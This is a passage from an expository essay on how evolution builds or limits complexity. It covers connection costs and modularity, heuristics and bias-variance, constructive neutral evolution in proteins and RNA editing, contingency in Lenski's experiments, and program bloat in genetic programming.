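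### What happens when connections have a cost

Rappeport and Nitzan's model does not penalize complexity, but a nervous system needs material to build each connection and energy to maintain it and send signals along it. Long connections also delay signals. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested how these drawbacks affect an evolving network. A network is *modular* if its nodes form clusters with many connections inside each cluster and few between clusters.

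They evolved small networks that received a pattern of eight pixels and had to answer whether there was an object in both the left and right halves. In half of the experiments, selection depended only on how many of the 256 possible patterns a network got right. In the others, it also favoured networks with shorter connections, although this counted in only a quarter of the comparisons between networks. They ran 50 experiments of each kind, each with a population of 1,000 networks over 25,000 generations.

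With a connection cost, the networks scored 0.42 on a standard measure of modularity, compared with 0.18 without it. The best network had separate modules for the left and right halves of the retina in 56% of the experiments with a cost, and in none without. Networks evolved with the cost were also slightly better at the task, with the median network answering every pattern correctly, compared with 98% for the other group. Clune and his co-authors suggest that fewer connections left fewer numbers for evolution to adjust.

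The team also searched for good networks with every combination of cost and modularity. High-cost networks with low modularity could perform perfectly, so selection for performance alone did not push populations away from them. Perfect performance went together with modularity only among the lowest-cost networks. The team then tested whether a bias in mutation could have the same effect as selection, but making mutations ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one neither reduced the number of connections nor produced modules.

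The modular networks adapted much faster when the task changed. Clune and his colleagues took networks that had solved the first task and switched them to detecting whether there was an object on *either* side. Those that had evolved with a connection cost needed a median of 3 generations to do this perfectly, and the others needed 65. When the order of the tasks was reversed, the medians were 12 and 222.5. A modular network already recognises objects on each side separately, so it only has to combine the two results in a new way. The networks had not been selected for adapting quickly, because the first task never changed while they were evolving.

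In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015), Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues found that connection costs can also produce modules made of smaller modules. Without a cost, their networks did not evolve this structure, even when the task was structured that way.

These networks are simple in that they have few connections, and they divide into parts that can be understood separately. Networks with a connection cost also became more modular on a task that needed information from all eight pixels at once, but the increase was smaller. A modular brain would therefore have less of an advantage in a world whose problems don't divide into separate parts.

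### Wiring in real brains

The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about a fifth of its energy at rest. According to Clune and colleagues, nervous systems and blood vessels provide the strongest evidence that selection acts directly on the cost of connections. Several studies suggest that the total length of wiring in nervous systems is close to the minimum, either because long connections are rare or because neurons are positioned to need the least wiring to reach the cells they connect to. The Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal was already writing about economy in the nervous system in the 1890s.

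A brain can save on wiring between neurons without becoming simpler. Moving two neurons closer together shortens the connection between them but doesn't remove any part of the mechanism. Having few long connections is more relevant to simplicity, because a brain that mostly connects neighbouring neurons can grow by a short rule.

Selection also can't remove surplus connections one at a time. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, so if they used all of the brain's energy, each would account for about two parts in a thousand trillion of the body's resting energy, which is far below the drift barrier. If fitness fell in proportion to the energy wasted, a mutation would have to add about 25 billion useless synapses, or 0.025% of the total, before selection could act against it in a population with an effective size of 10,000. Mutations that change how the brain grows may well affect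 that many at once. Such a brain could have an energy-efficient overall plan and still contain many useless connections.

Brains also use more than the minimum length of wire where the extra is useful. In a row of 100 neurons, each connected only to the next, a signal takes 99 steps to travel from end to end. One fibre joining the two ends reduces this to a single step but doubles the length of wire. Real brains have many long fibres, including those that connect the two hemispheres, and an animal that has to react quickly may benefit enough from them to justify the extra wire.

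### When goals change but their parts stay the same

Modules can also evolve without a cost on connections if the environment changes in a way that keeps the same smaller problems. Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon showed this in 2005 by simulating evolving networks, including some on the task with the left and right halves of a retina, later used by Clune and his co-authors. They changed the goal from time to time, with each new goal combining the same smaller problems in a new way, and called these *modularly varying goals*. The networks evolved a module for each smaller problem and adapted to each change by altering the connections between modules. When the goal stayed constant, the networks usually became tangled. Even a network that began with modules soon acquired connections across them, because these improved its performance on the current goal. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid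 Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) explains the effect mathematically, including why such changes can make evolution much faster than a constant goal does.

This differs from the frequent change in Rappeport and Nitzan's model, where knowing the old environment doesn't help in the new one. Such change favours organisms with few adjustable numbers. When successive goals share the same parts, change can favour organisms with a separate mechanism for each part, and there may be many such mechanisms.

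Bacteria provide some evidence from nature. In *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* (2007), Parter, Kashtan and Alon compared the chemical networks of species from different habitats and found that species in more variable environments had more modular networks. But a correlation can't show which of several possible causes was responsible. Clune and his co-authors doubt that many natural environments change in the required way, or often enough. In their own experiments, a connection cost in a constant environment produced about as much modularity as modularly varying goals did at their most effective, and the two together produced more than either alone.

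Modules may also arise because one genome has to do several jobs. The cells of an animal's body share their genes but use them differently. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010), in *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, argue that modularity evolves when a new pattern of gene activity has to appear without disrupting the old ones, which can happen even if the environment stays the same. A changing goal does not always produce modules, either. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* describes simulations of hosts and parasites in which the target kept changing as each side evolved in response to the other. The networks did not become more modular under any of the settings tried. Instead, they evolved to be very sensitive to mutation, which, like modularity, lets an organism change quickly.

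### Evolved development that generalises

Fast adaptation to a familiar task in a new combination resembles what learning researchers call *generalisation*, the ability to deal correctly with cases that were not in the training examples. In *How evolution learns to generalise*, Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) examined whether an organism's development can generalise. They simulated a network of genes that switch one another on and off as an embryo grows. The adult resembled an insect with four features, such as wings and antennae, each either present or absent. Eight combinations of these features formed a family, and selection favoured three of them in turn. The researchers then recorded which adults the evolved network tended to produce from random starting conditions.

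The forms the network evolved to produce depended on how often the favoured form changed. When it changed every two generations, the network produced a single compromise that matched none of the three favoured forms. When it changed only every four million generations, the network produced the first form and lost the ability to produce the others. At intermediate rates it produced all three and, less often, three further members of the family. No rate of change was enough on its own to produce the whole family.

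When fitness fell with the total strength of the connections, which favours having fewer of them, the network came to produce all eight forms, including five that selection had never favoured. This cost had removed connections between features that merely happened to occur together in the three forms that selection had favoured. A different cost, which penalised strong connections more heavily but left many weak ones, helped less. Random variation in the target also helped for a time, but the network eventually overfitted. If the cost of connections was too high, the network learned nothing about its environments, even though they were made of separable parts.

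Kouvaris and colleagues emphasise that none of this requires foresight. A connection disappears because its cost exceeds its present benefit, and the ability to produce new forms is a side effect. But their simulation followed a single typical genotype and accepted any mutation that made it fitter, however slightly. In a real population, genetic drift would determine whether the smallest improvements spread, so a connection with a negligible cost could remain.

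### Rules that work in most conditions

Animals also make decisions in changing surroundings that sometimes look irrational. Honeybees that expect a 50% sugar solution and receive 20% are more likely to abandon the source than bees that have never had anything better than 20%. Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014), in *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, argue that many such decisions come from rules that suit the conditions an animal normally meets. In the wild, recent food supplies help predict future ones, so a rule that relies on them can lead to mistakes in the laboratory, where the experimenter has removed that connection.

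Birds, insects and fish prefer a food source they found when hungry to an equally good one they found when well fed. An animal that can't tell directly whether times are good or bad can use its own hunger as a sign. In simulations, a rule that gives more weight to food eaten when hungry evolved in environments that alternated slowly between rich and poor, because choosing well matters most in poor times.

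A rule can leave more offspring on average and still lose out over time. One that leaves 4 surviving offspring in a good year and 0.2 in a bad one averages 2.1, while one that leaves 1.5 and 1 averages 1.25. But growth multiplies from year to year, so after one good year and one bad year, a lineage with the first rule has shrunk to 0.8 of its original size, while one with the second has grown to 1.5 times. When all members of a generation face the same conditions, selection therefore favours rules that avoid disaster, and an animal following one will seem too pessimistic. Rappeport and Nitzan's model has the same property, because the type with the highest average logarithm of fitness wins in the long run. Where offspring spread out over many patches of habitat and good conditions last for several generations, Fawcett and his co-authors expect animals to seem too optimistic instead.

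These explanations show why a rule that looks wrong in one setting can be right over a lifetime, but they don't show that the rule is simple. Some of the models work only if the animal tracks its reserves and future options. Fawcett and his co-authors also warn against adaptive storytelling, since the same bias may have several possible explanations, including limits on how nervous systems work and deviations too small to matter. They propose testing whether a bias is stronger in species from more changeable environments. The bees' reaction also occurs in bumblebees, starlings and various mammals, but researchers have not found it in goldfish, toads, chickens or pigeons, and it isn't clear whether habitat explains the difference.

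Other work compares simple rules with the best possible ones. In *Trust your gut*, Higginson, Fawcett and colleagues (2018) found that an animal guided by its bodily state can do almost as well as one that learns about its environment by ideal Bayesian reasoning. If the learning is costly, selection should favour the simpler mechanism. *Optimal visual search with highly heuristic decision rules* reports that several simple, fixed rules are close to optimal for finding a target without moving the eyes. Such a rule should evolve more easily than a complicated one, and two individuals may search equally well using different rules.

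Competition can also favour simple rules by leaving no time for more complex ones. In the simulations in *The Janus face of Darwinian competition*, agents could sample an option several times before choosing it. Moderate competition allowed them to evolve repeated sampling, but extreme competition forced them to decide after one sample. Deciding that quickly was the best strategy for each agent under the circumstances, though the population as a whole could have benefited from more careful choices.

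### Heuristics in people

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue in *Homo Heuristicus* that people often make more accurate judgements when they ignore information. Their best-known example is take-the-best, a simple rule for deciding which of two things is greater in some respect. *Cognitive Processes in Decisions Under Risk are not the Same* illustrates it with the question of whether Milan or Modena has more inhabitants. Someone using the rule checks clues from most to least reliable and decides on the first one that distinguishes the two cities. Milan is the capital of its region and Modena is not, so they pick Milan and ignore the remaining clues.

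To test such a rule fairly, researchers fit it and its rivals to one part of the data and compare their predictions for the rest. A complicated formula nearly always fits the first part better. On the second part a simple rule sometimes wins, because it has less capacity to fit accidents. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, explain this by dividing a method's expected error into parts:

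expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the error that remains no matter how much data there is, because the method makes a wrong assumption. Variance is the error that comes from having seen one particular sample. Noise is error that no method can avoid. A simple rule usually has more bias but less variance.

Suppose the true strength of a clue is 1.2. A rigid rule always treats it as 1, so its squared error is always 0.2², or 0.04. A flexible rule estimates the strength from *n* observations, without bias and with an average squared error of 1/*n*. The flexible rule is therefore more accurate only with more than 25 observations, and an animal with a short life and few chances to learn may never make that many.

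The main criticism is that the simple rule did not succeed because it ignored data. *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) proves that take-the-best is equivalent to Bayesian reasoning by someone whose initial beliefs are so strong that no evidence can change them. The same is true of tallying, a rule that counts the clues on each side and gives them equal weight. Ordinary regression, which relies on the data alone, is at the opposite extreme. Methods between these extremes, which combine initial beliefs with evidence, predicted better than either.

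The example above shows why. With 25 observations, the rigid and flexible rules both have a squared error of 0.04. The average of their answers has half the rigid rule's bias and a quarter of the flexible rule's variance, so its squared error is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. On this view, a heuristic beats regression because some initial belief is better than none, and a method that also used the evidence would do better still.

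However, Parpart and colleagues leave out the effort of calculation, which an animal can't ignore. To weigh all the evidence, a brain needs memory, time and a way to judge how far to trust its initial beliefs. Natural selection can supply these beliefs as an inherited rule that worked for earlier generations. Whether selection also favours the machinery for correcting them depends on how much the correction improves survival and how many resources it uses.

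Ignoring information does not always make a decision easier, either. Bobadilla-Suarez and Love (2017), in *Fast or Frugal, but Not Both*, found that although take-the-best uses fewer clues than tallying, people took longer to apply it and did worse with it under time pressure. Take-the-best required them to focus on the right clue and ignore the rest. When the researchers changed the layout to make the right clue easier to find, take-the-best became the faster rule.

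## How convoluted solutions build up and stay

Selection can keep a decision rule or a network simple, but many mechanisms inside cells have far more parts than they seem to need. Trypanosomes, the single-celled parasites that cause sleeping sickness, have twelve protein-coding genes in their mitochondria, and the ribosome that translates them has 126 subunits. The equivalent ribosome in yeast has 73 subunits and translates seven genes. Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues (2021), in *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later*, think the extra parts most probably bring no benefit.

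Genetic drift can explain how a useless part spreads if it does little harm. But mutations that remove the part must keep arising too, so drift alone doesn't explain why it stays for hundreds of millions of years. Other parts may have come to depend on it, or every path back to a simpler mechanism may include a step that works worse than the current one.

### How a useless part becomes indispensable

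*On the Possibility of Constructive Neutral Evolution* (1999), by the molecular evolutionist Arlin Stoltzfus, describes how such dependence can arise. Suppose that protein A does its job alone and that protein B, which the cell keeps for another purpose, happens to stick to it. The contact has no effect, and Stoltzfus calls it an *excess capacity*. Then a mutation damages A so that it folds properly only with B attached. Selection would remove this mutation if B were absent, but with B in place the mutation does no harm, so drift can carry it to fixation. A now depends on B, so selection preserves the contact, even though the cell is no fitter than when A worked alone.

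The process is called *constructive neutral evolution*. "Neutral" means only that drift outweighs selection at each step, so a step may be slightly harmful. Selection still removes any variant in which the job fails. Mutation sets the direction because there are many more ways to damage A than to repair it. *Domestication of self-splicing introns during eukaryogenesis* explains that A could become independent again, but that more of the possible mutations deepen the dependence than reverse it.

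Stoltzfus was generalising a model that Patrick Covello and Michael Gray had published in 1993 to explain RNA editing. In trypanosomes and their relatives, the kinetoplastids, many mitochondrial genes lack letters that their proteins require. The cell copies such a gene into RNA, then inserts the missing letters and cuts out surplus ones. Short guide RNAs, encoded on separate small circles of DNA, mark where to make these changes. The system makes thousands of insertions and can involve more than 70 proteins. Most organisms make the equivalent mitochondrial proteins from genes that don't need this editing.

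Covello and Gray proposed that the ability to edit came before the faulty genes. The reverse order is hard to explain, because a cell that couldn't correct faulty genes would have died. In their account, enzymes that had other functions could correct an occasional error once the first guide RNAs appeared. Deletions that had been fatal then did no harm, and they accumulated until the cell could not live without editing.

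This becomes nearly irreversible when many sites are involved. Suppose the system can correct 100 sites in a gene, and mutation removes a letter from these sites ten times as often as it restores one. If neither change affects fitness, about 91 of the sites will eventually lack their letter. The cell can do without editing only if all 100 are intact, and the chance of that at any given moment is about 1 in 10¹⁰⁴. With five such sites, the chance would be about 1 in 160,000.

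Real lineages have escaped this dependence despite those odds. *Hydrophobicity-Driven Increases in Editing in Mitochondrial mRNAs during the Evolution of Kinetoplastids* compares a gene that one trypanosome edits along its whole length, a related species edits only at one end, and another doesn't edit at all. Although the dependence is difficult to undo one mutation at a time, a lineage could escape it in a single step by copying an edited RNA back into DNA, which would restore many letters at once.

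The scheme also requires the excess capacity to cause almost no disadvantage. By Lynch's figures, a bacterium that made a typical amount of a useless protein would have a disadvantage of about 4 × 10⁻⁴, or 40,000 times the drift barrier. Selection would easily remove the protein even if his critics are right that the figures are much too high. So in bacteria, the spare contact would usually have to involve something the cell already makes for another reason. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues note that bacterial molecular machines are often streamlined, which fits this expectation. They also acknowledge that the theory is still largely verbal and that most of the proposed examples are speculative.

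### A proton pump rebuilt from its ancestors

The best test so far concerns a pump that acidifies compartments inside cells. The pump includes a ring of proteins in a membrane. In animals, the ring contains one copy of Vma16 and several copies of Vma3. Fungi have a third protein, Vma11, in one position next to Vma16, and yeast cells need all three. Finnigan, Hanson-Smith and colleagues (2012), in *Evolution of increased complexity in a molecular machine*, investigated how Vma11 became necessary.

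They compared 139 modern sequences and inferred the most probable sequences of the proteins that existed before and after the change, more than 800 million years ago. Vma3 and Vma11 descend from a single duplicated gene. The team synthesised the ancient genes and put them into yeast that lacked its own versions. Yeast without a working pump can't grow when calcium levels are high, so growth showed whether an ancient protein worked.

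The ancestral protein could replace either Vma3 or Vma11, and could partly replace both at once. Together with the ancestral Vma16, it restored growth in yeast that lacked all three modern proteins. After the duplication, each daughter protein could do only one of the two jobs.

To find out why, the researchers fused ancient proteins to one side or the other of Vma16, which fixed their place in the ring. The ancestor worked on both sides, but one daughter worked only on the clockwise side and the other only on the anticlockwise side. Each had lost the ability to bind a neighbour that the other could still bind, so the cell needed both.

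Of the 31 amino acid changes on the line leading to Vma11, just one was enough to stop the ancestral protein from doing Vma3's job. One of the 25 changes on the other line badly impaired the protein's ability to do Vma11's job but didn't eliminate it, so other mutations probably contributed. Joseph Thornton, the senior author, summed up the result in the University of Chicago's *Scientists use ‘molecular time travel’ to recreate evolution of complexity*: "complexity increased because protein functions were lost, not gained."

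The experiment shows that harmful mutations and a duplicate gene could have produced the three-part ring without any improvement, but it can't rule one out. A growth test in a dish will miss a fitness advantage of one part in 100,000, which is large enough for selection to favour in a yeast population with an effective size of a million. Finnigan and colleagues accept that specialisation may have raised fitness, but they found no evidence that Vma11 had gained a new function.

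### The hydrophobic ratchet

Many proteins work in pairs or larger clusters, and biologists usually assume that this grouping is useful. Hochberg and colleagues (2020), in *A hydrophobic ratchet entrenches molecular complexes*, tested this assumption on the receptors through which cells respond to steroid hormones such as oestrogen. They reconstructed an ancestral receptor from more than 500 million years ago and found that it formed pairs but, as far as they could measure, worked just as well alone.

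Their proposed explanation for its persistence begins with the surface where the two copies meet. Some amino acids mix with water and others, the *hydrophobic* ones, don't. A protein that floats by itself needs the first kind on its surface, because hydrophobic patches there make it unstable or cause it to clump. When two copies bind, the surfaces between them are hidden from water, so hydrophobic mutations there do no harm. Mutation produces hydrophobic amino acids more often than an exposed surface could tolerate, so they build up. The pair then can't separate without exposing them. In UChicago Medicine's *A simple rule drives the evolution of useless complexity* (2020), Hochberg says that the proteins "became addicted to their interaction".

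One branch of the receptor family did stop pairing through this surface, but the surface did not return to its earlier state. An extra tail on the same protein now covers the patch. Removing the tail destabilises the protein, so this branch now depends on the tail instead of on pairing.

Hochberg and his co-authors then examined hundreds of families of paired proteins in a database and found signs of the same hydrophobic build-up in most of them. The build-up would make these pairs hard to separate, but it doesn't show that they were useless to begin with, because useful pairs accumulate hydrophobic amino acids in the same way.

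*An Assessment of Quaternary Structure Functionality in Homomer Protein Complexes*, a later analysis of clusters made of identical proteins, also concludes that clustering probably contributes nothing to the biochemical function of a significant fraction of them. But it found signs of selection on the surfaces where the proteins touch. Cysteine, which can form bonds in the wrong places, is much rarer there than mutation alone would make it. Amino acids on the two sides of the contact also tend to change together. Both findings are consistent with proteins that now have to assemble correctly, whatever the reason they first clustered.

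### Does complexity increase by default?

In *Biology's First Law* (2010), the palaeobiologist Daniel McShea and the philosopher Robert Brandon argue much more broadly that wherever there is variation and heredity, diversity and complexity tend to increase unless selection or some constraint prevents it. By complexity they mean how many kinds of part an organism has, or how much its parts differ from one another, whether or not the differences do anything. They illustrate this with a new picket fence. Its boards start out alike, but over the years one loses some paint, another cracks, and the boards become increasingly different without anyone intending it.

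The same thing happens to two body parts that start out equal and vary independently. If the size of each changes at random by about 0.1 millimetres per generation, they will typically differ by about 1.4 millimetres after 100 generations. There is also some evidence from fruit flies. Leonore Fleming and McShea reported in 2013 that laboratory mutants, which live under much weaker selection than wild flies, were on the whole more complex in this sense than normal flies.

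In *Puzzles for ZFEL* (2012), Martin Barrett and other philosophers objected that mutation and drift are themselves causes of evolution. They argue that if no causes act at all, diversity and complexity stay the same. The dispute is partly about which processes count as the background, and it does not affect the calculation about the two body parts.

The assumption of independent parts matters more. If one set of genes builds every board in the fence, a mutation changes all of them alike and the fence stays regular. McShea and Brandon's claim can therefore be true alongside the finding that mutation favours simple forms, because parts diverge where separate genes control them, while shared instructions keep producing repetition. Random damage can also remove a part, as it removed many genes from *Buchnera*. Accumulated differences supply raw material, but something else, such as the dependence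 that Stoltzfus described, has to turn them into a mechanism with many necessary parts.

### Why every step has to work

Dependence between molecules is one case of a more general limit on what selection can undo. Unlike an engineer, Jacob's tinkerer must keep the machine running while changing it, because each generation must survive and reproduce with whatever it has. Selection cannot reach a simpler design if animals with the intermediate forms would be worse off than those that kept the existing one.

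The usual example is the recurrent laryngeal nerve, which controls most of the muscles of the voice box. It leaves the brain as part of a larger nerve, travels down the neck into the chest, loops under a major artery and returns to the throat. In fish, the corresponding nerves run fairly directly to the gills, passing behind the arteries that supply them. As land animals' necks lengthened and their hearts moved backwards, the artery pulled the nerve along. In a giraffe, the nerve detours nearly four metres.

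If the giraffe's neck reached its length over a million generations, the nerve's detour grew by an average of four thousandths of a millimetre per generation, so no single addition was likely to matter much. A direct route would require the nerve to pass to the other side of the artery in the embryo, and that change can't happen in small steps.

Direct nerves do occur in people. In fewer than one person in a hundred, the nerve on the right side goes straight to the voice box, because the artery it normally loops under developed in the wrong place. That artery often runs behind the gullet instead and can press on it. The shorter nerve therefore comes with a rearranged blood supply, so selection can't choose the nerve alone. (The detour isn't completely wasted, either, since the nerve sends branches to the windpipe and gullet on its way back up.)

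Later structures also depend on earlier ones during development. Vertebrate embryos grow a stiff rod called the notochord, which in most species largely disappears as the backbone forms around it. The notochord sends the chemical signals that organise the spinal cord, so an embryo without one fails to develop properly, even though an engineer might design a spine without a temporary rod. The philosopher William Wimsatt calls this dependence *generative entrenchment*. The more that is built on an early step, the more a change to that step will break, and the less likely a mutation affecting it is to be an improvement.

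### Telling a neutral origin from an adaptive one

If some features are useless by-products, biologists need a way to recognise them. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin complained that biologists rarely consider that a trait may have no purpose of its own. Instead, they argued, biologists divide an organism into traits and invent a purpose for each, and when one story fails they try another. The human chin, for example, may just be where two growing regions of the jaw meet. The spandrels in the title are the tapering spaces left where rounded arches meet beneath a dome. They are a consequence of putting a dome on arches, but in St Mark's in Venice the mosaics fit them so well that a visitor might think the architect designed the spaces to hold them.

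Ernst Mayr replied in 1983 that biologists should rule out adaptive explanations before turning to chance, because nobody can prove that a trait arose by chance. The biologist Eugene Koonin has since argued the opposite, that biologists should assume a neutral origin until someone shows otherwise. Neither starting point suits every trait, but comparing how much a trait reduces fitness with the drift barrier gives at least a rough idea of which to use.

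Showing that a part is essential today doesn't show how it originated, because constructive neutral evolution also makes parts essential. For example, many of the proteins that process RNA in plant chloroplasts are vital to development, but according to *Plant organellar RNA maturation* there is no evidence that the vast majority regulate anything or make RNA processing more efficient.

Comparisons with relatives are more informative. If a related species does the same job equally well with fewer parts, the extra parts may have arisen neutrally. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues consider reconstructing the ancestor the best method, and its results can support either a neutral or a useful origin. Experiments on ancient haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, suggested that its first step from single proteins to pairs may have been neutral. The next step, from pairs to groups of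 four, immediately made a useful change to how the protein bound oxygen.

If it makes no difference whether a letter is correct in the DNA or only after editing, mutation should create and remove edited sites freely. *High Conservation of Translation-Enabling RNA Editing Sites in Hyper-editing Ferns* reports that some ferns have kept sites where editing creates the signal to start making a protein, or removes a signal to stop, much longer than other edited sites. This suggests that editing at those sites is useful now, perhaps as a switch. The sites could still have arisen neutrally and acquired a use later, and most of the other sites may never have had one.

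### The bacteria that learned to eat citrate

Reconstruction works backwards from one history, but experiments can also repeat evolution from the same starting point. *E. coli* normally can't take in citrate when oxygen is present. In Lenski's experiment, only one population began to feed on it, after about 31,000 generations, and its numbers later rose sharply. The other populations had also gone through billions of mutations without evolving this ability.

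In *Historical Contingency and the Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population of Escherichia coli* (2008), Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski considered two explanations for the change. It might have required one extremely rare mutation, which could have happened at any time. Or an earlier mutation that only this population had might have made it possible. They used frozen samples to restart the population from different points in its past. If the first explanation was right, citrate users should appear at about the same rate from every starting point.

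No citrate users appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Later samples produced citrate users significantly more often, which indicates that some preparatory mutation had arisen by generation 20,000.

*E. coli* already has a gene for a protein that brings in citrate, but the gene is switched off when oxygen is present. Genome sequencing later showed that a copying error had duplicated a stretch of DNA and placed the second copy of the gene next to another gene's switch, which is on when oxygen is present. At first the bacteria grew only slightly better, but further mutations, including more copies of the same stretch, improved their growth. This is a good example of tinkering, since the bacteria gained a new food by reusing a gene and a switch they already had.

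Erik Quandt and colleagues reported in 2015 that one earlier mutation had helped the bacteria live on acetate, a waste product, and had also kept the first weak citrate users from dying out. Once citrate use had improved, the same mutation became a handicap, and further mutations in that gene reduced the activity of the enzyme it encodes to below its original level. Citrate use therefore evolved with the help of a change that the finished mechanism did not need.

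Dustin Van Hofwegen and colleagues disputed the conclusion in 2016. They grew *E. coli* with citrate as the main food and obtained 46 independent citrate users, some within as few as 12 generations. They concluded that the rarity of citrate use in Lenski's flasks was an artefact of the conditions. Their result shows that *E. coli* in general needs little evolutionary change to use citrate. But it doesn't contradict the replays, where glucose was available and a weak citrate user had to compete with cells that were good at eating glucose. How much an outcome depends on history varies with the environment, because the environment determines which first steps give an advantage.

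### One function, many programs

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (2003), Lenski and three colleagues had followed the evolution of a complex function in more detail. Their organisms were computer programs that copied themselves, mutated and competed for processing time. A program earned extra time for performing any of nine logical operations on binary numbers. The hardest, EQU, compares two numbers digit by digit and marks where they match. The only logical operation available as a basic instruction was much simpler, so a program had to combine several uses of it to perform EQU.

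EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when the researchers also rewarded simpler operations, but in none of 50 when they rewarded only EQU. Populations needed usable intermediate steps to evolve EQU, but no particular step was essential. They took different routes, and EQU could still evolve when the researchers stopped rewarding some of the simpler operations.

In some populations, EQU required an earlier mutation that had lowered fitness when it appeared. The program that first performed EQU differed from its parent by only one or two mutations, but it relied on many earlier ones. In one closely traced population, removing any one of 35 instructions from that program left it unable to perform EQU.

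The finished programs all produced the same answers, but the number of instructions that EQU depended on ranged from 17 to 43. Programs were rewarded for the right answer, so one with more than twice as many necessary instructions could do equally well as long as it copied itself fast enough. The programs had simple rewards and no bodies to maintain, which made it easy for convoluted mechanisms to survive. But they show that selection for a function can place very few limits on the mechanism.

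### Would evolution do the same again?

Gould thought that if life's history were run again from the beginning, the result would be quite different. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris thinks much of it would be familiar, because unrelated lineages often arrive at the same solution. Octopuses and vertebrates, for instance, independently evolved eyes with a lens and a retina.

Blount, Lenski and the biologist Jonathan Losos reviewed the evidence in *Contingency and Determinism in Evolution* (2018). In laboratory replays, populations that start out the same often change in parallel, especially in overall performance, as Lenski's twelve did. In nature, *Anolis* lizards on the four largest Caribbean islands repeatedly evolved similar body types, such as a short-legged form that lives on twigs. They conclude that evolution is surprisingly repeatable among close relatives, but less so the longer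 two lineages have been separate. They also caution that nobody knows how common convergence is overall, because biologists notice the cases where it happened, and it is much harder to count the times a lineage faced the same problem and evolved a different solution.

Lineages that evolve the same function also don't necessarily evolve the same mechanism. Jacob had already pointed out that the light-sensitive cells face the light in an octopus's eye but face away from it in a vertebrate's. The eyes differ because each lineage's eye evolved from the tissue it already had.

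A protein's past changes quickly come to affect how it can evolve. In *Contingency and Chance Erase Necessity in the Experimental Evolution of Ancestral Proteins* (2021), Victoria Xie and colleagues reconstructed several ancestors of one protein family and repeatedly selected each for the same new binding abilities. Distantly related ancestors acquired these abilities through almost entirely different mutations, because earlier changes, harmless in themselves, had altered which later mutations would work.

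Needless complexity can also evolve repeatedly. *Recurrent sequence evolution after independent gene duplication* found at least eight other duplications in which the two copies of the proton-pump gene seem to have diverged in much the same way as Vma3 and Vma11 did in fungi. If the extra part is as useless in those lineages as it appears to be in yeast, they have converged on the more complicated ring because the mutations that lead to it are common. The fact that many lineages share a solution therefore does not by itself show that it is simple or good.

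## What happens to program length when programs are evolved

Digital organisms have to copy themselves, so extra instructions slow their reproduction. Researchers also evolve programs for practical jobs, such as predicting the strength of concrete. In those experiments the computer does the copying, so a program's length has no direct effect on how many offspring it has. Most of these programs still keep growing, although we might expect their lengths to wander up and down.

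The usual method is *genetic programming*, which the computer scientist John Koza popularised in the early 1990s. The computer generates a population of random programs, runs each on a set of test cases and mostly picks high scorers as parents. Lissovoi and Oliveto (2019), in *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming*, describe the standard form, in which a program is a tree with functions such as + and × where it branches and inputs and constants at the tips. Mutation changes part of a tree. Crossover replaces a random branch of one parent with a random branch of another. The two branches can differ in size, so the offspring can be longer or shorter than either parent.

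*Bloat* is growth in program length without a matching gain in performance. Bloated programs take longer to run, are harder to read and may do worse on new cases. Koza already noted this, and *Node Preservation and its Effect on Crossover in Cartesian Genetic Programming* (2025) still describes it as a consistent problem. In *Minimalist Genetic Programming*, Trujillo (2026) gave up evolution, built programs using rules borrowed from a theory of human grammar, and tested them on tasks that are hard for standard genetic programming because of bloat.

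### Why programs bloat

One explanation for why evolved programs grow is that there are more long programs than short ones. With four two-input functions and six input variables, there are 144 possible trees with one function and 6,912 with two. Each further function multiplies the number by a factor that approaches 96. William Langdon and Riccardo Poli showed that, beyond a certain length, the proportion of programs with a given score hardly changes. Good long programs therefore outnumber good short ones by almost the same ratio as long programs outnumber short ones overall. Once improvements become rare, a population that drifts among equally good programs will mostly come across long ones. This is compatible with simplicity bias, because most of the programs that produce a simple output can be long.

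Another explanation is that inactive code protects the working code. Crossover usually does harm when it hits an instruction that affects the output and none when it hits one that doesn't. In *Complexity Compression and Evolution* (1995), Nordin and Banzhaf put this into an equation. In slightly different notation, a program's share of the population changes in each generation by a factor of about

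(*f*/*f̄*) · (1 − *p* · *q* · *w*/*l*).

Here *f* is the program's score and *f̄* is the population's average. The program has *l* instructions, of which *w* work. It undergoes crossover with probability *p*, and a crossover in its working part is harmful with probability *q*.

Suppose *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.8. A program with 50 working instructions and no inactive ones passes on its abilities intact 28% of the time. With 450 inactive instructions added, it does so 93% of the time, so for the same score it leaves more than three times as many intact copies.

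The equation also gives an advantage to short working code. If two programs each have 500 instructions, but one needs 40 of them to work and the other needs 50, the first leaves about 1.6% more intact copies, so it can spread even if its score is 1% lower. Nordin and Banzhaf describe this as a built-in pressure towards short and general solutions, which observers will miss if they measure only total length. But inactive code weakens the pressure. In programs of 50,000 instructions, needing ten fewer leaves only 0.014% more intact copies.

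The third explanation, *removal bias*, depends on where inactive code lies in a program tree. It tends to be in small branches near the tips, so removing a small branch often does no harm, while removing a large one probably removes working code too. The size of the branch inserted in its place matters much less. On average, successful offspring have therefore lost a smaller branch than they gained, which makes them longer than their parents.

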